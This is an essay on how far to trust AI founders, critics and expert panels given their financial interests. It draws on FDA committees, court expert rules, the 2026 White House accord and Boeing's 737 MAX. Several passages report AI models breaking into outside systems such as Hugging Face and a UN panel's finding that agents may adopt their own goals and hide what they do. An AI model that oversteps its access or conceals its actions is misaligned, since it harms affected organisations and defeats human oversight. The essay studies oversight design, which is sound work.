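Jensen Huang is an obvious target for the charge that sellers play down danger. Hong notes that Nvidia's market value has risen with demand for AI and that it is now the world's most valuable company. A slowdown in AI development would probably reduce sales of its chips. Huang said there was no chance of the world ending by 2030, but a chip seller might well say that whether or not it was true, so his confidence should hardly change a listener's estimate of the risk. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

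Huang partly answered the charge in his interview with CBS, where he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He could also argue that a disaster would hurt Nvidia as much as anyone. That gives him good reason to want to know the truth, but less reason to tell the public if it would frighten his customers.

Some of what Huang says could hurt Nvidia. He says that a laboratory that cannot control its AI must close, and AI laboratories are some of Nvidia's best customers. He would be unlikely to say that just to sell chips, so a listener can reasonably take this standard more seriously than his forecast, even though he gave both within a few days of each other.

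### Do warnings serve the people who give them?

Huang made the opposite charge against people who warn about AI. He told CBS that their claims made no sense to him, so they must have ulterior motives, though he did not know what those were. Like Jerome Pesenti's low opinion of Musk, the charge rests on the view that the warnings are wrong, so it cannot help a listener decide whether they are.

His complaint that laboratory leaders want relief from existing laws is more specific, and people can check it against the leaders' proposals. But a sincere executive might have to ask for an exemption from competition law, and so would one who wanted a cartel, so we can infer little about an executive's motives from the request.

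David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a more detailed accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, but Sacks claimed that Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would pass laws that overloaded smaller companies with paperwork. Anthropic had been the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report on safety.

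Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported a law aimed at the largest developers. Zeff, who had heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech, thought it sounded genuine. He added that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve antagonizing the federal government.

Sacks's worry that SB 53 would give Anthropic an advantage over small rivals was reasonable, since smaller laboratories later had a similar fear about the federal testing framework. But OpenAI would have gained the same advantage, and it lobbied against the law, saying that it preferred uniform federal rules. If SB 53 had mainly benefited large laboratories, more of them would probably have wanted it. Anthropic might still have gained in other ways, for example by earning a reputation for responsibility that attracts customers and staff. Sacks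 was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, so his view of regulation also fitted his background.

Some critics think warnings work as advertising, because a model that frightens its makers sounds powerful. Senator Bernie Moreno's complaint about Amodei, made shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, relied partly on this suspicion. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) applies it to the summer's break-ins. The paper argues that companies present their own failures of testing and oversight as startling behaviour by machines, which hypes the models and shifts blame away from the people who built and deployed them.

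Blaming the model is convenient for a company that might face a lawsuit. But Anthropic's account of its break-ins also described a configuration error and missing safeguards, which a company trying only to make its models sound impressive would have had good reason to omit. Raising alarm can also hurt a company's business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). That does not prove that the company's warnings were sincere, but it makes them a riskier way to advertise.

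A founder's general warning about AI probably falls somewhere between the two warnings in the table. It may lose the founder political support and some customers, but bring fame and perhaps investors. Calling for every company to slow down also hurts the founder's business less than slowing down alone. Admitting a specific failure in the company's own product is better evidence, because hardly any company would invent a break-in by its own model.

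### When companies question their critics' motives

OpenAI's dispute with safety groups in 2025 shows that investigating motives can reduce what the public hears. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming that it had strayed from its non-profit mission. Encode, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, filed a brief supporting his case. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode and six other non-profits that had criticised it, demanding their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

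Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the number of groups opposing the company's restructuring had raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Those are fair questions, because if one rival had paid for all seven groups, their agreement would have counted for little more than a single opinion. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety non-profit, said the subpoenas were meant to silence critics, and pointed out that many people in AI safety also criticise Musk's company, xAI. Zeff found many non-profit leaders would talk to him only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups.

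Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. His comment deserves more weight than Kwon's defence or Steinhauser's attack, because employees rarely criticise their employer in public unless they mean it. But it is still only his opinion of the company's conduct, and he may not have known everything its lawyers knew.

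### Evidence from drug approval

Medicine has better measurements of how financial ties affect expert advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and many of them have worked for drug companies. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with the interests they had reported. The data covered 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

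The study's results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that members with a given tie had twice the odds of voting for the company seeking approval as members with no ties. For illustration, suppose that members with no ties vote for the company 60% of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Votes for the company, if untied members favour it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company seeking approval | 1.49 | 69% |
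| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sits on an advisory board for that company only | 4.97 | 88% |

Money from several rival companies seems to do less harm than money from one. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media. She warned that regulators who only counted ties would lose some good advisers along with the bad. The study cannot show that the ties changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose doctors who already like their drugs to sit on their boards.

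Biased members do not necessarily change a committee's decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, researchers found in 2006 that more than a quarter of FDA committee members had financial ties to industry, but that removing their votes would not have changed the result of any of the 221 meetings reviewed. The table helps explain this. If a quarter of a 12-person committee voted for the company 69% of the time instead of 60%, the company would gain about a quarter of a vote on average. A founder who is a minister's only adviser has no colleagues to offset any bias.

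Founders at a hearing are more like the members of the public who speak to FDA advisory committees than like the committee members, because they argue for a position but have no vote. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies of these committees and found mixed evidence that financial ties affected members' votes. Speakers with financial conflicts, however, were consistently more likely to support the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If 60% of speakers without conflicts supported a drug, those ratios would mean that 82% to 90% of speakers with conflicts did. Selection may explain much of this difference, because companies have an incentive to bring people who will praise the drug.

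These figures probably understate the interest of someone like Huang or Amodei, who has far more at stake than a doctor with a consulting contract. Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, so they resemble the doctors with exclusive ties. Huang sells to many competing laboratories, but that does not balance his interests as a doctor's ties to rival drug companies might, because Nvidia does better if all the laboratories buy more chips, whichever one wins.

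### Critics have interests too

Independent experts have interests too. On 21 September 2026, a United Nations panel of 40 experts published a brief on the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's findings that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

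Four days later the British outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The UN's stated safeguard, according to its *FAQ*, is that panel members must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The *FAQ* also states that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

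It is harder to say which way these ties would bias the panel. A donor who wanted OpenAI to do well might prefer a brief that blamed the model or played down the danger, but would be unlikely to welcome one that said the company had neglected basic security. A listener has reason to discount a particular conclusion because of a tie only if they can tell which conclusion the tie favours. Otherwise, the tie is mainly a reason to ask for more information.

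The panel had not published much of that information. In July, Tucker and colleagues had pointed out that the panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, the conditions or the members' individual interests. They said this was not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the integrity of the panel's most prominent members. They wanted itemised declarations so that nobody would have to take the panel's independence on trust.

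The critics disclosed connections of their own. One critic, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article had received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers could take both facts into account, but the missing declarations had still not been made.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, a research institute he had founded. Kahl (2026) explains in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the report needed researchers who answered to its chair, and that Mila could employ them. Officials assessed possible conflicts of interest but did not publish the assessment.

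In July 2025 Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds AI safety research. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, later received a grant from it of up to £697,756 over 21 months. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2026, the government replied that the advisory board has no role in choosing who gets grants. That addresses the most serious worry, that Bengio helped choose his own organisation. In its answer, the government did not say what interests board members had declared or whether any had stepped aside from discussions. Kahl calls these "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist", and notes that the grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio himself.

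Bengio's many appointments are also hard to weigh as credentials. They are strong evidence in his favor if the UN, the European Union and Britain each examined his work separately, but later appointments add less if those bodies chose him partly because earlier ones had, just as the guru's followers add less. Kahl points out that outsiders can't tell which happened. The same applies to a founder whom one committee invites because another already has.

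A whole field can have a shared financial interest, and Goldman thinks outsiders find this harder to notice than one person's stock holdings. He suggests that researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. Safety researchers can expect more grants if people think AI is dangerous, just as other AI researchers can if people think it is promising. People who sell outside testing also benefit when companies' own tests look unreliable. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) that companies building AI "cannot credibly evaluate their own products". They may well be right, but several of them work for Forum AI, which develops independent evaluations and stands to benefit if others agree.

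Even people who represent the public may depend on industry money. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies help fund. Kanter and Mankowitz write that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists.

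A grant that pays researchers' salaries is a much smaller stake than shares worth billions of dollars, although people also care about reputation and friendships, which can't be declared as a dollar amount. When both sides have interests, a legislator should discount each side's claims according to how much it has at stake, which may leave one side much more credible than the other.

### Why an interest does not refute an argument

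Listeners need to trust a founder only on the parts of a case they cannot check. Musk's fortune was therefore irrelevant to his argument to the governors about competition, but it was relevant to his claim about what he had seen.

Most arguments about AI combine claims that a layperson can check with claims that a layperson cannot. Goldman calls the second kind esoteric and expects them to make up much of any expert's argument. Suppose a founder says that a 45-day wait before release would make the public less safe, because attackers would keep using a flaw that the new model fixes. Anyone can see that this follows if the flaw is serious and the company can't fix it another way. But the company may be the only one that knows whether those two conditions hold, so a legislator should discount the founder's word on them and ask for the test results.

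A speaker with a financial interest can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out contrary evidence. The best remedy is often an opponent with the opposite interest. Goldman suggests that if one expert keeps answering the other's objections while their own go unanswered, a layperson has some reason to think the first expert knows more, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. Amodei argues for slowing down and Huang argues against it, so each has good reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. But both want the world to buy more AI, so a committee that heard only from them might never hear an objection that would cost them both money.

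## How do courts and public bodies weigh practical experience?

Each side in an American lawsuit often hires its own expert, and federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide which experts a jury may hear. Under the current text, which appears in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, experience can qualify someone as an expert just as training or education can, so a mechanic who never went to college may give an opinion about brakes. But the side that calls the mechanic must still show that the opinion will help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

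### An engineer's opinion about a tyre

The leading case on engineers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993 a rear tyre blew out on a minivan Patrick Carmichael was driving, and the accident killed one passenger and severely injured others. The Carmichaels sued the tyre's maker and distributor. They relied largely on testimony from Dennis Carlson, a tyre-failure analyst who had worked as an engineer at the tyre company Michelin for ten years.

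Carlson wanted to testify that the tyre was defective. The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, which can also happen when people drive on a tyre that is underinflated or overloaded. He looked for four signs of such misuse:

1. More wear on the tyre's shoulder than in the centre.
2. A groove where the tyre had pressed too hard against the wheel.
3. Discoloured or otherwise deteriorated sidewalls.
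4. Marks on the rim of the wheel.

If he found fewer than two of the signs, and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he concluded that the tyre had a defect.

The tyre was about five years old, bald in places, and had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson conceded that it showed all four signs to a limited degree, but judged each insignificant. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, he looked at photographs of the tyre but did not inspect it until the morning of his deposition.

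The trial judge accepted that Carlson was qualified but excluded his opinion, and the Carmichaels lost. An appeals court disagreed, holding that the Supreme Court's reliability test from Daubert, a 1993 case, covered scientific principles but not observation based on skill or experience. On that view, an engineer relying on experience would have faced an easier test than a scientist relying on experiments.

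All nine Supreme Court justices held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony. They saw no clear line between science and engineering, and they noted that all experts, unlike ordinary witnesses, may give opinions about events they did not see. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. The judge can skip any question that does not suit the subject.

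Eight justices also upheld the exclusion of Carlson's opinion. They considered whether he could reliably determine why this particular worn and punctured tyre had failed, and did not reject inspection by sight and touch in general. Other experts use that method, but nothing in the record showed that they normally drew distinctions as fine as his.

Carlson had inferred a defect mainly from the lack of strong evidence of misuse. A founder who says a model is safe because tests found no sign of danger is reasoning in a similar way. How much a clean result shows depends on how often the tests would have found the danger if it existed. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the tests never raise false alarms. If the tests catch half of all dangerous models, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 11%. If they catch 95%, it falls to about 1%. A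 founder who has run hundreds of tests may know roughly what share of dangerous models they catch, and a legislator should ask for that figure.

### What an experienced witness has to explain

The rule's drafters revised it in 2000 to reflect these decisions and added official notes on witnesses who rely mainly on experience. These witnesses must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion, why it is enough to support that conclusion, and how they applied it to the facts.

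Suppose a founder tells a committee that 30 days of testing before release is enough, because the company has tested models for years. Under the drafters' standard, the founder would have to explain how that experience supports the choice of 30 days. If the company had found 40 serious problems in its models, six of them after the thirtieth day, a 30-day limit would have missed 15%. The committee could then decide whether that was acceptable. Elon Musk's statement to the governors in 2017 that he had seen the most advanced AI might have helped qualify him as a witness, but it did not explain how what he had seen supported his conclusion.

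Some judges still admitted doubtful expert opinions and left juries to assess them. The rule changed again on 1 December 2023, after six years of committee work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the committee's reporter. The new text makes explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the expert's method, so the expert may not claim more than the method supports. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* notes that the amendment was meant to "clarify and emphasize" an existing standard.

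The committee was particularly concerned about overconfident forensic experts, such as those who match fingerprints or bullets. William & Mary's *2023 Amendment* quotes a draft of the committee's note, in which the committee advised these experts to avoid claiming absolute or 100% certainty. Jensen Huang's claim that there is a "0% chance" the world will end by 2030 is that kind of statement.

Courts are a useful but incomplete model for policy. They mostly ask what caused a past event, whereas legislators have to decide what to do about future events that may be unprecedented. A legislator who ignored every opinion that would fail Rule 702 might have almost no opinions left to consider on catastrophic risk, from either side. The rule also does not require experts to be independent. Each side pays its own experts, and the opposing lawyer can question them about the money. A founder at a Senate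 hearing may face no opposing lawyer, and no judge checks the founder's method beforehand.

### Who sits, who writes and who decides

Governments that set up advisory bodies on AI usually control the influence of people who build the technology by choosing who serves on those bodies, who drafts the advice and who acts on it.

| Body | Who sits | Who writes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Experts who are independent of AI providers | The panel | The European Commission |
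| International AI Safety Report | An academic chair, expert writers and advisers nominated by governments | The chair and the writers, after companies and others comment on drafts | Each government that reads it |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | A founder as chair, with researchers and officials | The taskforce's staff | Ministers |
| US Homeland Security AI board (2024) | 22 members, of whom 13 were chief executives | The board and the department | The homeland security secretary |
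| US presidential science council (2026) | Mostly founders and executives | The council | The president |

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest membership rule. Members of its scientific panel must have technical expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also declare their interests publicly. In June 2025 the European Commission invited applications for 60 places. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects a model poses a risk across the EU, but the Commission decides whether to act.

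The independence requirement excludes the people who know most about unreleased models, including Dario Amodei and his staff. The Act partly makes up for this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a company. A separate advisory forum includes large firms, start-ups, academics and civil society, so companies can explain what a rule would cost them without also judging whether their own models are dangerous. But the panel still has to know what information to ask for, and former laboratory staff are probably better at that than people who have never worked in a laboratory.

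The International AI Safety Report gives companies a more limited role. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of mostly academic researchers drafts it. Companies can comment on the drafts and have mistakes about how their models work corrected, but they cannot insist that the writers remove a conclusion they dislike. The report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026, summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so governments still have to make the value judgements.

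In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead a new £100 million taskforce on frontier AI models. He had co-founded Songkick, a concert-tracking website, and had studied machine learning at university. In a Financial Times essay that spring, he called for slowing the race to build what he called "God-like AI" and said he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. The government said he had agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) or tools for making them safe.

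Selling shares removes the clearest financial reason to favour a company, but the seller may still have old friends there or believe the company is doing good. Hogarth also did not have to rely on his own technical judgement. When he arrived, the department had one full-time researcher who had worked on frontier AI, and he began hiring more. His experience of starting organisations suited him well to that job. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It still tests frontier models, which is some evidence that he built something useful.

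In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security took the opposite approach to the EU's by giving the AI executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang seats on a board that advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The heads of an airline and an oil company also joined, which made sense because their companies would have to use AI safely rather than sell it. Civil rights leaders and academics had seats too. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that recommended voluntary practices for developers and infrastructure operators. The next administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025, so there was little time to see whether the advice worked.

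President Trump's science council relies even more on people from business. In March 2026 he named its first 13 members, including Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. At least ten had founded companies. The physicist John Martinis, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2025, was the best-known researcher, and none of the members was known mainly for work on AI safety. By contrast, 20 of the 30 people President Biden appointed to the council in 2021 were members of the US national academies, which elect researchers for their scientific work.

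The council covers all of science and technology, and its members know a great deal about chips, nuclear power and fusion. On AI safety, many of them would be advising the president about their own products or investments. The council can only advise, but it may have more influence than its formal power suggests, because a president with no independent panel of comparable rank has no obvious way to check its advice.

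### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the US government went beyond asking founders for advice by leaving them responsible for carrying out the safety measures. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI, with the leaders of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. All except Pichai founded or co-founded their companies.

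The signatories agreed that companies which train and release frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems or could help with biological or chemical attacks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
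4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that they acknowledged it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The following week, founders and investors at a technology festival in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's approach (KQED,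 *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, 2026).

The accord has merits beyond its supporters' enthusiasm. It committed six companies to the outside evaluation that Amodei and Huang had both called for. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and companies can change their own procedures faster than legislators can write a law. If companies keep their promise, the accord could make the most difference at those such as Musk's xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

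However, nobody has to keep the promise. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord sets out few details and no consequences for breaking it. The four layers do not require companies to publish what an auditor finds or to hold back a model that fails. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, mainly objects that companies can define "the scope and scale of their own oversight". For example, a company could hire an excellent auditor and ask it to examine only the controls that already work well.

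According to Basu, Amodei himself told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Sacks argued that existing laws would punish careless companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Both are right about the law, but a lawsuit does little good if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

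According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The report exposed another weakness in the accord, whose second layer depends on an internal team. OpenAI already had people who could see the danger. An independent board committee might have helped if their warnings had reached it.

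In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are settling public questions in private. She quotes Altman's remark that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. This is a value judgement, not something Altman learned by building AI, though it may be reasonable, and most people accept the same trade-off with cars.

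Austin also describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a joint body that would coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. The companies said their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, but no agency has that role for AI.

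The government still has some power over the companies, but not in a form that makes the accord more reliable. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several signatories when they signed. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Austin notes that the trade commission's chairman also joined, and fears that officials could use competition law against companies that coordinate a slowdown while tolerating cooperation they like. Even a knowledgeable founder who faced that risk might hesitate to warn the public.

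### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have let manufacturers check their own work for decades, under a much stronger law than the accord. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. But the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

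Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights, a single sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

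An international group of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about Boeing's MCAS software to judge it properly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA had received only fragmented information about the change. The group also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who did the FAA's work.

In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee published a longer and harsher account. It reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who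 responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work.

People inside Boeing had the knowledge that might have prevented the crashes, as those who value builders' experience would expect, but it did not reach the people who could have insisted on a change. Similarly, the warnings about Challenger's seals did not reach the officials who made the final decision to launch.

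Delegation was one cause among several, and possibly not the main one. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of a safe system and that the FAA should keep it. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA itself decided to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. Having government employees do all the certification work would not by itself have prevented that decision.

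Regulators delegate because they have few alternatives. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told a Senate committee that bringing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Manufacturers' engineers also know the aircraft better than any official could. While this system was in place, accidents on scheduled American airlines killed only one passenger between the spring of 2009 and the end of 2018.

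In December 2020 Congress kept the FAA's system of delegation but changed it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act gave the FAA power to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and required it to assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work, and they must tell the FAA about systems that could take control away from the pilot. The FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a new critical feature. The act also gives legal protection to manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

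These changes reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification staff in a way that made retaliation harder. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

AI companies under the accord have more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA could refuse to certify the MAX or ground it, as it did after the second crash. An AI company that ignores its auditor breaks a promise but can still release its model. But aviation regulators had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations, while an official with the power to halt the use of a frontier model would often have to decide with much less evidence.

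### Keeping the knowledge without handing over control

Public bodies can use what founders know without giving them the final decision. The simplest way is to hear them as witnesses and make them disclose their interests. The US House of Representatives requires private witnesses to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not their shares. When Senator Kennedy asked Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. A written form could ask every witness about shares, including those held through investment funds, without relying on a senator to raise the subject.

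Disclosing a conflict of interest works less well than people expect. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it by having volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar, advised by people who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A committee should therefore ask the founder for evidence as well as a disclosure of interests, and have someone else examine the evidence.

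Another approach is to let builders advise on a decision without voting on it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which decides whether substances cause cancer, sometimes needs the knowledge of specialists who have worked for an affected industry. It invites them to its meetings, but they may not draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final classification. An AI agency could do the same with a founder, who might explain why a proposed test would miss a certain kind of failure but would take no part in the decision. This works only if the voting members know enough to tell a good technical objection from a self-serving one.

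Founders who become officials can sell their shares, as Hogarth did, or recuse themselves (stay out of decisions that affect their interests). US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver or an exemption. Recusal suits people with a few narrow interests. Someone whose fortune is in a company that trains frontier models would have to stay out of almost every important decision about those models, so a government would gain little by appointing them.

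Independent assessors with inside access can learn much of what the founder knows without relying on the founder. METR's staff did this at Anthropic's invitation, though Anthropic could withhold much of the evidence from the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant without needing an invitation, and they can walk around freely and talk to the people who run the plant.

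Who chooses and pays the assessor also matters. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less.

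An AI auditor's conclusions are harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney, so the effect might be smaller for AI, or the temptation to please the client might be greater. The third layer of the White House accord resembles Gujarat's old system in that the company picks its auditor. A government could keep that layer but have someone other than the company pick the auditor. Khanna's proposal would change who reads the result.

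Inspectors who spend years with the same engineers may come to see things their way. The nuclear commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most. Each move loses some of the familiarity with the plant that made the inspector useful, and a regulator of AI companies would face the same trade-off.
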